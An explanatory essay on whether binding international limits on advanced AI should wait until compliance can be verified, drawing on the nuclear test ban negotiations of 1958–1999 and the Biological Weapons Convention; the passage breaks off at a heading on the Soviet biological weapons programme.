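# Should Limits on Advanced AI Wait Until Compliance Can Be Verified?

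## What it means to make AI limits wait for verification

In the debate over international control of artificial intelligence (AI), supporters of verification-first say that binding limits on advanced AI should not take effect until inspectors and instruments can detect violations to an agreed standard. Supporters of the rival position, limits-first, say that limits should take effect with existing checks and that better checks should follow. Both camps use "binding limit" to mean a legal obligation between states not to exceed a stated bound.

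Suppose two rival states, such as the United States and China, discuss a cap on the computing power used to train any one AI model. One government accepts the cap in principle but will sign only once it is sure it can catch the other side cheating. The other replies that nobody knows when that will be possible, and that AI will have advanced further by then. They could disagree in this way even if both were bargaining in good faith.

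In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether a ban on nuclear weapons should wait for verification. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes their opening proposals. On 14 June the American Bernard Baruch proposed an international atomic authority whose controls would take effect in stages. The United States would give up national control of its atomic activities only as far as each stage required. Five days later the Soviet Union's Andrei Gromyko proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons first and settle how to enforce the ban afterwards. A later Soviet ambassador, Tsarapkin, compared the American approach to quarrelling over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. The chapter points out that an American might have replied that hunters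 may be wasting their time if they do not know whether the skin will keep.

### Why states want verification, and what a verifier must establish

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement; monitoring is just the gathering. The evidence can come from a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which negotiators call national technical means, or from on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place where a violation could occur. States want verification because restraint by one side alone can leave that side weaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that such restraint may not even make that side safer, because a state that develops AI carefully still faces the hazards of a rival's careless system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025),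 a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, therefore says an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each party can tell if the others comply.

A government may have reasons to refuse a limit even if compliance can be verified. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not verify, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. Better inspection could satisfy Washington, but a government that fears a cap would keep it in second place would object even if it could verify compliance perfectly.

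Most proposals start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training compute of that year's most powerful models at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. They say a verifier would have to catch unauthorized training runs and data centres that exceed the permitted capacity or otherwise break the rules. Other proposals cover automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. More than a thousand AI-company employees appealed to the US government about such research in July 2026. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests limiting how long AI agents may work on their own and monitoring how much computing a company uses to run its models internally.

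*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover research as well as computing, because better algorithms and data would otherwise let AI keep advancing under any compute cap. Research is much harder to detect than computing. Scher cites an earlier analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP, which is a ten-thousandth of a top training run of 2024. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers need more chips to confirm them, which makes their work easier to detect.

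Baker and colleagues divide the job of verifying a limit on large-scale computing into two parts. The verifier must establish that declared computing does what its owner says, which requires evidence that each model came from the reported code and data and that any required safety tests gave the reported results. The verifier must also establish that no undeclared computing is going on. This requires the owner to account for the full use of known data centres, and the verifier to rule out hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips large enough to matter.

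A sensible cheater will target the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of spotting a falsified log but a 30 per cent chance of spotting a hidden site (the numbers are only illustrative), the cheater would build the hidden site, and the chance of detection would be 30 per cent. Baker and colleagues apply this scheme only to thousands of high-end chips running for months. They also keep enforcement separate from verification, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it verifies nuclear safeguards and refers apparent breaches to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. A verifier need not catch the cheater in the act, since the parties can agree to treat refusal to cooperate as a violation.

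### Adequacy, readiness and breakout

No amount of evidence can prove that a state has never cheated, so governments look for adequate verification, which can detect a violation that matters early enough for them to respond. The United States has applied a test of this kind for decades. It has called treaties effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). SIPRI's *Conclusion* to the 1985 book calls adequate verification the only standard that can sustain a workable system.

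Someone still has to decide how large a violation matters, how likely detection must be, and how quickly it must happen. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that technical evidence narrows the range of sensible answers and political actors choose among them. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept. Such judgements can change while the evidence stays the same. According to SIPRI, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all reported excellent compliance with the SALT limits on US and Soviet missiles, but the Reagan administration rejected SALT on the same evidence.

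Verification readiness is the point at which tools, access rights and inspectors can detect violations to an agreed standard. AI has no agreed standard yet. A usable one might require a nine-in-ten chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP within thirty days of its start, and governments could argue over each of the three numbers. They would also have to say which tools they are waiting for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, though they are unsure how effective these would be. They expect that cheats could get around devices in or attached to AI chips until research has advanced substantially.

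How soon is soon enough depends on breakout time, the time from the start of a violation to the moment the violator has gained a decisive benefit from it. What remains of that time once the violation comes to light is the detection lead time:

detection lead time = breakout time − time to detection

If a forbidden training run takes five months and yields its benefit on the day it ends, inspectors who notice it after two months leave their government three months to act. If they notice it after six, the model already exists and its owner has probably copied it, so detection, in Daley's phrase, "provides information, not a warning". The time available also depends on what counts as the start. A cheater who must first build a secret data centre needs longer, though perhaps not much longer, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives around four months as the fastest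 construction of a frontier data centre to date.

### What the condition can hold up

A government can make four acts wait for readiness: opening talks, signing an agreement, bringing it into force, and tightening a limit that already binds.

Demanding verification first is hardest to defend against the charge of delay when even talks must wait. Talks bind nobody, and engineers need them to learn what their instruments should detect. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that some tools can check only one kind of claim, and that their builders want companies and governments to say which claims come first. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in demand for it. Even opponents of a treaty can accept talks. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, welcomes continuing dialogue and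 crisis channels but advises the United States to sign nothing. People who want limits first can also hold up talks. Soviet negotiators repeatedly wanted agreement in principle on disarmament before they would discuss inspection, arguing that inspection without disarmament was espionage.

Signing a treaty settles its text, but it can take years for the treaty to enter into force. The SIPRI book lists several arms-control treaties that governments had signed but not brought into force. In the meantime, a signatory should not defeat the treaty's purpose, but this duty is far lighter than obeying the cap. A government that refuses to sign until the tools are ready therefore gains little protection and gives up the chance to write down what "ready" means. The charge of delay is strong here too, unless signing itself creates pressure to hold back before the rival does, as R Street fears.

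The case for requiring verification first is strongest at entry into force, because an honest party first becomes vulnerable when the obligation starts to bind. Whether this condition amounts to delay depends on how the treaty is drafted. The treaty could specify the tests that verification tools must pass, appoint a body to judge the results and set a date for its decision. If each party may instead decide for itself whether it is satisfied, any of them can veto entry into force indefinitely.

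Blocking a stricter limit on training compute is more harmful than it looks, because the old limit stays in place but allows more capable systems over time. Finke notes that AI would continue to improve under a fixed cap through better data and algorithms. Finke discusses the conditions for raising a cap, not lowering one, but in both cases it is hard to find a condition that captures the true level of risk and can be judged without dispute. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation, founded at the start of that period, would specify the conditions for further development. The limits would therefore begin before anyone had settled the criteria for changing them.

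### The argument from delay

Critics of verification-first reason as follows:

1. The limit waits until the parties judge verification ready.
2. Readiness has no agreed definition, and measurement alone cannot supply one.
3. Every state whose consent the agreement needs helps to judge readiness, including a state that does not want the limit.
4. AI changes while engineers build the tools, so the tools may be out of date when they arrive.
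5. A reluctant state can therefore postpone the limit indefinitely without ever refusing it.

Cold War diplomacy offers a precedent for using verification this way. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the SALT talks, wrote that President Nixon had directed the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Smith added that Nixon must have known how little chance the demand had. MIRV development then outpaced the means of verification. SIPRI judged that a ban on testing MIRVs would have been simple to verify, but that verifying deployment after development is extremely difficult or impossible.

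Daley expects a similar contest over any compute threshold, in which some objections will expose real defects and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". A 2026 essay in the online magazine Persuasion warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) could become too small to monitor.

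The conclusion does not follow for every agreement, because a deadline, or a judge whom no single party controls, would make the third premise false. A demand for inspection does not prove reluctance either. SIPRI concedes that nobody has established how much of the Cold War concern with verification was sincere, and adds that governments can hide insincerity just as easily behind grand agreements in principle.

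### The argument from collapse

Defenders of verification-first start from the incentives of a state that is already under a limit:

1. A state that breaks the limit while its rival obeys gains an advantage.
2. With the checks now available, the rival would not see the breach in time.
3. Each government knows that the other faces this temptation, and cannot be reassured by promises.
4. Open societies find secret violations harder to carry out than closed ones do.
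5. The limit therefore holds back the honest parties, who fall behind or leave, and it collapses after rewarding the cheater.

*Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper (Koonin 2026), supplies most of these steps. Koonin expects the incentive to defect to grow as AI becomes more decisive in war, and expects compliance to be genuine and observable in democracies but optional in authoritarian states. Koonin also claims that outsiders could not distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cloud cluster from running a weather forecast. That may be true for a training run of modest size. But Daley describes frontier training as an industrial undertaking with thousands of chips, heavy power use and cooling. This gives inspectors something to find, although the same machines may also do permitted work. How far the second premise holds therefore depends on where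 negotiators set the cap.

The R Street Institute cites Japan's 1934 withdrawal from the 1922 naval limits and the Soviet biological-weapons programme that continued in secret despite the 1972 ban as historical examples. Only the Soviet example is relevant to verification, because Japan left openly and better inspection would not have kept it in.

This argument also does not by itself support waiting. R Street concludes from the difficulty of detection that the United States should avoid enforceable limits altogether, and Koonin turns to transparency and resilience instead of a treaty. Anyone who wants a limit later must also assume that adequate verification tools are attainable. Writers who want limits first dispute the need to wait for such tools. AI Frontiers holds that advanced tools "are not a prerequisite", because human inspectors with broad access to AI companies could begin work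 now. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that restraint is rational only when each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained, but requires only that cheating be detectable and have serious enough consequences to make compliance the better choice, not that each side be certain.

### What would decide between them

The risk of a cap with imperfect checks depends on how much a cheater would gain. An honest party would risk little if a breach brought a short lead that it could make up, but even a small chance of an unseen breach might be too much if the breach brought a lasting monopoly. Daley adds that a state expecting to win such a monopoly would have little reason to accept monitoring.

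How early inspectors detect a violation matters separately from how likely they are to detect it. Slow inspectors may be adequate if the violator needs years to benefit, but even very good ones may fail if the benefit arrives in weeks. For AI, the time available depends on whether the decisive step is building a data centre, finishing a training run or using a trained model to develop its successors.

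Finally, the case for waiting depends on how fast AI advances compared with verification research. Waiting leads to a sounder agreement if verification tools are catching up, but makes the problem harder if AI is pulling ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. Automated research could make verification harder or easier. Scher points out that automated researchers are easy to copy and harder to find than human ones, but that monitoring them intensively would raise fewer legal and moral objections. The decision whether to wait also affects both speeds. A cap that all sides obey would slow AI and give verification researchers more time,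 whereas a cap that one side secretly breaks would slow only the side that complies.

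## The nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1999

The longest-running dispute over verification in arms control concerned a ban on nuclear test explosions. Designers rely on these tests to find out whether a new warhead works, so a ban would make new weapons slower to develop. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened formal talks in October 1958. In 1963 they banned tests everywhere except underground, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground tests. Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has still not entered into force.

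At first the two sides divided much as they had in 1946. Moscow wanted testing to stop before anyone set up a control system, while Washington wanted the controls first. In 1957 the Soviet Union moved part of the way. It offered to accept control posts on its territory before signing a treaty, and it agreed to a British suggestion that technical experts study how to monitor a ban. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, follow the negotiations from there to 1963 and compare the scientific claims of the time with what seismologists later learned. (CTBT stands for comprehensive test ban treaty.)

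### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Radioactive debris and sound waves reveal a nuclear test in the atmosphere or the ocean. A deeply buried explosion traps its debris and leaves only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in a 1988 report that a monitoring network must detect a signal against background noise, identify its source and, if the treaty limits the size of tests, estimate the explosion's size. It must do this even though the country being monitored may be trying to hide or disguise its tests.

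Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 for the Conference of Experts. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the year before (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), and those data were in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had announced that Rainier had not been detected more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres.

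The experts accepted one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. Western delegates pointed out that a host country could reverse the reading at most stations by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations staffed by the state under suspicion.

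The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to examine the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

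On 21 August, both delegations recommended a system based on Penney's plan, but they did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. Richards and Zavales explain that the two governments also disagreed about the purpose of the conference. Moscow thought the experts were working out the details of a treaty that would certainly follow, whereas Washington thought they were finding out whether a treaty was feasible.

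### How confidence fell

In October 1958 the United States conducted the Hardtack II nuclear tests in Nevada. Data from them suggested that far more earthquakes resembled explosions of a given size than the experts had assumed, and that first motion was harder to read. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the Geneva system would identify 90 per cent of events only at about 20 kilotons and above, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

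Washington had grounds for revising its view. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told senior officials that the Hardtack data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data. But only two of the eight underground explosions had produced signals good enough to assess the system, and the new estimates later proved much too gloomy. Richards and Zavales set Romney's 1959 figures beside later findings:

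| Question | Estimate in 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more worldwide each year | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that a dense global network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations |
| Explosion that produces magnitude 4.75 | About 19 kilotons | About 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |
| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion | 100 to 500 | About zero |

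While officials were studying the Hardtack results, the physicist Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, proposed the theory of cavity decoupling. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground hole, the surrounding rock springs back instead of deforming permanently, and less energy passes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, helped present the theory in Geneva and later recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". Soviet delegates eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

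Decoupling was a real problem, though a smaller one than Latter's figure implied. A White House panel led by Lloyd Berkner thought a cavity could probably reduce an explosion's apparent yield about tenfold. Chemical explosions in 1960 broadly confirmed the theory but showed a factor below 300. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* warned that even several years' work might leave the question unresolved, and that any underground ban in the meantime would carry some risk. Cavities were also hard to build, and a cheater would have had to build one in secret. A US project planned a cavity for a small, 100-ton shot in 1962, expecting it to cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting construction.

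The panel also recommended a large research programme, and Congress paid for it. US spending on basic seismology had been about $0.7 million a year, while the panel's plan called for roughly $18 million. The money helped build a network of about 125 standardised stations around the world. It also supported research that led to a much better way of identifying explosions, by comparing waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along its surface. When their interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake produces much larger surface waves than an explosion. Seismologists were still establishing this in 1963, too late to help the negotiators.

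### A halt without verification

The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year once negotiations began. All three powers hurried through a last series of tests and stopped that autumn, with no agreed way to verify the halt. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, describes the halt as a success that ended in failure. It held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

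The Soviet return to testing is some of the best evidence for the argument from collapse. The Soviet tests had clearly been in preparation for some time, while the American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case that looked like a plan to resume testing. A panel under Bethe concluded that the Soviet Union had made sizeable gains in weapon design and had done much of the preliminary research during the halt. Yet Moscow announced that it was resuming tests, and a seismic network could not have given Washington useful warning, because it cannot detect warhead design or the preparation of a test site. The United States needed protection against sudden withdrawal as well as secret cheating, and keeping its own test programme ready could have provided some protection against withdrawal.

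In March 1963, Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee three conditions for any test ban treaty: verification must deter violations, any undetected violation must be too small to upset the military balance, and the treaty must not leave the United States unprepared if Moscow changed its mind (*Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963).

### Three inspections against seven

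In February 1960, during the halt, the United States offered a compromise between verification-first and limits-first. It proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which it equated with about 20 kilotons, and to lower the threshold as joint research improved monitoring. It also dropped its demand to inspect every suspicious event and asked instead for a quota, expected to be about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold on the condition that all sides also refrain from smaller tests, but it did not accept the quota.

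The leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium on smaller tests. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, they lost the chance to do so at the Paris summit in May when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In August, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three inspections. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted inspections only to send in spies.

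Khrushchev renewed his offer of on-site inspections in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, and said he would allow two or three a year. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already suggested two to four. Dean denied this in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) and insisted the figure had been eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the two sides had talked informally, with no interpreter. The United States lowered its demand to seven in February 1963, but the Soviet Union kept its offer at two or three.

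Seismology did influence the number of inspections the United States asked for, but Washington also changed the share of unidentified events it wanted to inspect. Rusk told the Senate that the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes had fallen by a factor of two and a half, which had allowed the reduction to seven inspections. But seismologists could only estimate how many ambiguous events there would be, and someone else had to choose what share to inspect. Dean had explained the earlier American range of 12 to 20 as one inspection for every five unidentified events, since Soviet scientists expected about 60 such events a year and American scientists expected up to 100. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) shows Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also working from 60 suspicious events. One in five would still have meant 12 inspections, but McNamara thought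 that six, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test.

The number of inspections the Soviets offered had even less to do with earthquakes. It was three in 1960 and two or three in 1962, though estimates of seismic activity had changed greatly in between. Dean says that Deputy Foreign Minister Kuznetsov rejected any scientific link between the number of unidentified events and the number of inspections. Khrushchev thought inspections unnecessary and offered them as a political concession. A note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) quotes his explanation that he had agreed to a quota "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences".

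A simple calculation shows why no instrument could have settled how many inspections were enough. Suppose that monitors flag 60 events in a year, that five are secret tests, and that inspectors pick events at random. The chance of reaching at least one test would be 23 per cent with three inspections, 36 per cent with five, and 47 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious events, unless they failed to find the right spot on the ground. Either way, a government still has to decide what risk of exposure would deter its rival and how much a single hidden test would matter. The American plan assumed that one test would achieve little and that a militarily useful series would be noticed, but John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought careful planning could conceal such a series.

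Both leaders had room to compromise. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree how to carry them out. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, an April 1963 press report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, described a Western idea for 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

But the sides also disagreed about what to settle first. In a letter that month, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that he wanted to fix the number of inspections first, while they wanted to start by settling most of the procedures. Rusk thought the procedures mattered more than the number. An inspection would deter little if the host could delay the team or keep it away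 from the site. On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections.

### What the 1963 treaty left free

After dropping inspections, the negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and agreed on the text in ten days. The treaty did not provide for inspectors or an international control body, because each side expected its own national technical means to be enough to verify compliance. Underground tests remained legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963.

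The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had been the public's main reason for wanting a ban. But Richards and Zavales see little sign that it held back nuclear weapons development, at least by the superpowers. They count more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India, about one a week. More than a hundred of these tests involved several explosions.

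Those tests are a measure of what was lost when the two sides failed to close the gap between three and seven inspections, but a comprehensive treaty in 1963 would not have stopped all of them. France and China refused to sign even the partial ban. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, backed the partial ban on condition that the government keep up an extensive underground test programme, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its monitoring. Kennedy accepted these conditions, so the government was committed to underground testing before the treaty took effect.

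### The threshold treaty and the Joint Verification Experiment

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to hold underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The dispute over verification was about how to estimate the size of explosions that large, since nobody doubted that seismometers could detect and identify them.

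The same explosion can produce seismic signals of different strengths in different rock. There were hints of this as early as 1960, when Soviet scientists fired 660 tons of TNT and reported that the signal was as strong as a five-kiloton test in Nevada would produce. Latter refused to believe them because they gave no supporting details, but their report was consistent with what seismologists later found.

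Formulas that Richards and Zavales quote show how much this mattered under the threshold treaty. If *m* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons, then:

- at the Nevada Test Site, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- at the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A legal 150-kiloton test would therefore register about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet signal would infer a yield of more than 450 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts allowed for some difference between the sites but disagreed about how much. In the 1980s the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

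*The politics of verification: Limiting the testing of nuclear weapons* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how, between 1982 and 1990, the two governments renegotiated verification for this treaty and a companion agreement on peaceful explosions. Neither agreement had been ratified, though both governments had observed them since 1977. The renegotiation produced new procedures and changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance, but Van der Vink and Paine found that it also showed how technical arguments could serve a political agenda.

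The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 gave both sides measurements they could compare. In August, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. Besides taking seismic readings, they placed cables in holes near the explosion. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists calculated the yield from the wave's speed. This independent figure let them check how strong a seismic signal an explosion of that size produced at each site. The Soviet Union had by then accepted American inspectors under a missile treaty, so the old objection to foreigners at military sites had weakened. The two governments signed new verification protocols in 1990, and the threshold treaty entered into force that December.

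The limit had thus stayed in effect for more than a decade without the verification its American critics wanted. A side that cheated would have gained little, since it could test legally at up to 150 kilotons and a much larger explosion would have stood out. The experiment made the treaty easier to ratify, but neither side had needed it to start observing the cap.

### Twenty years of preparation and a Senate defeat

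Work on a comprehensive ban had continued with far less publicity. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from many countries designed a global monitoring system and tested parts of it. Daley treats the group as evidence that technical cooperation can come before political agreement, though the work took two decades and could build on existing arms-control institutions. When governments began negotiating a comprehensive treaty in January 1994, they had more evidence to start from than one test and a disputed seismogram. The group was preparing a worldwide trial with about 20 groups of linked instruments and 30 single stations. Richards and Zavales expected this sparse network to detect smaller events than experts in 1960 had expected the much denser Geneva system to detect.

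The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring system uses seismic stations, instruments that detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and others that sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty also settled the 1958 dispute over who could order an inspection. A request needs 30 votes in a council of 51 states, so an unidentified event does not trigger an inspection automatically and no single state can veto one. But inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, which requires 44 named states to ratify it.

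On 13 October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that a cheater could hide very small tests, or larger ones in cavities, and that the United States might itself need tests to keep its ageing warheads reliable. Better monitoring could answer only the first argument, since a senator who believed the country needed to test would have had reason to reject even a perfectly verifiable treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), arguing for a second Senate debate, saw wider harm in the rejection because states without nuclear weapons were unwilling to discuss new restrictions until the nuclear powers moved towards disarmament.

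The monitoring network has since detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, which took place between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton and took place while the network was still incomplete. About nine-tenths of the planned 337 facilities now operate to the required standard. But the United States and China have signed the treaty without ratifying it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

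North Korea did not try to hide its tests, however, and the debate is now about smaller explosions. *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, explains that the line between zero yield and a very low yield can blur, and that a government can call an activity an experiment rather than a test. Negotiators in 1959 worried about missing explosions of up to 20 kilotons, whereas the concern now is explosions far smaller than one kiloton, whose military value is much less certain. The United States would need to decide whether such tests could give China or Russia an important advantage before it could judge whether the network is adequate.

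### Was verification the real obstacle?

Daley's point that political actors decide how much verification is adequate, within technical limits, comes from Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist at the University of Maryland. Her book *The Politics of Verification* follows the test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the assumptions behind US verification policy shaped domestic debates in ways that made stable agreement harder. A treaty needs a coalition of supporters both within and between countries, and those groups want different things from verification. *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019) extends the criticism to arms control generally, arguing that treating it as a mainly technical way to stabilise deterrence had become a hindrance. Gallagher directed a US government task force on the test ban treaty in 2000 and 2001, according to her curriculum vitae (2026).

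The timing of the treaties supports Gallagher. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, even without the Geneva network. If monitoring had been the real obstacle, a treaty should have followed soon afterwards, but it took almost 30 more years. Technical evidence did constrain the bargaining, however. The 1963 treaty covered exactly the environments that both sides thought they could monitor from outside, and Washington demanded fewer inspections as its earthquake data improved.

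Several objections exposed real defects. First motion was a very unreliable way to identify explosions, because background noise often hid the start of the signal. Gnome, an American test in New Mexico in 1961, revealed a flaw in the Soviet plan for choosing where to inspect. Seismologists misjudged its location and estimated its depth at 130 kilometres instead of about 350 metres. Under the Soviet rules they would have classified it as an earthquake, and the real site would have been outside the inspection area. The United States was also right to refuse a Soviet veto over inspections, since a state that had cheated could have blocked the inspection that would expose it.

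Other objections were cover for opposition to the ban or to inspections. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) reports that General Maxwell Taylor told officials in April that the Joint Chiefs did not think a test ban was in the national interest. The Chiefs also complained about safeguards, but no number of inspections would have met their main objection. Soviet negotiators refused for months to consider the Hardtack data on the grounds that the instruments were not identical to those the Geneva experts had specified. When the Americans tried to meet Soviet seismologists in July 1963, they were told that all of them were away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable.

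Soviet fear of spying is harder to classify. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, and Eisenhower hoped that inspection would open Soviet society to outside observers. Soviet leaders therefore had a sincere reason to resist inspections even if they did not intend to cheat. More accurate seismometers would have reduced the number of visits needed, but even a few visits might have revealed too much.

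A ban might have come sooner if Washington had not insisted on a quota of inspections. The best chance was in the spring of 1960, when both sides accepted a threshold of seismic magnitude 4.75. Differences in rock would have made that limit stricter for the Soviet Union, stopping tests above about 2.5 kilotons at its Kazakhstan site while allowing American tests of up to about 10 kilotons in Nevada. Within a decade, the United States could have monitored the limit without inspectors. Until then, it would have risked some hidden tests, which McNamara considered a smaller danger than having no treaty.

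Dropping the demand for inspections is much less likely to have produced a comprehensive ban in 1963. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved one even if the two governments had agreed on a number of inspections, and a treaty with no inspections would have fared worse. The Chiefs and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and the demand for inspections let them argue against a ban without saying that. It also won over senators who might have accepted a ban they trusted. Dropping the demand would have lost those senators' support without changing the Chiefs' minds.

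## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, nine years after the test-ban negotiators gave up on inspections, and came into force in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins as weapons, but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is the strongest evidence from arms control for the argument from collapse.

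### Why the ban had no inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons because talks that also covered chemical weapons were making no progress. British officials accepted that nobody could verify such a ban in the usual sense, since a vaccine plant contains much of the equipment that a weapons maker needs, but they still thought it worth having. Their draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports that a state had used biological weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union left this out of the text they agreed in 1971. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

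The United States could accept a treaty without verification because it had already given up the weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, without waiting for other countries, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. His advisers thought germs were a poor weapon because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials also worried that a large US programme would teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The treaty therefore required nothing that the United States had not already done, and any Soviet restraint would be a gain.

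### The Soviet programme and its discovery

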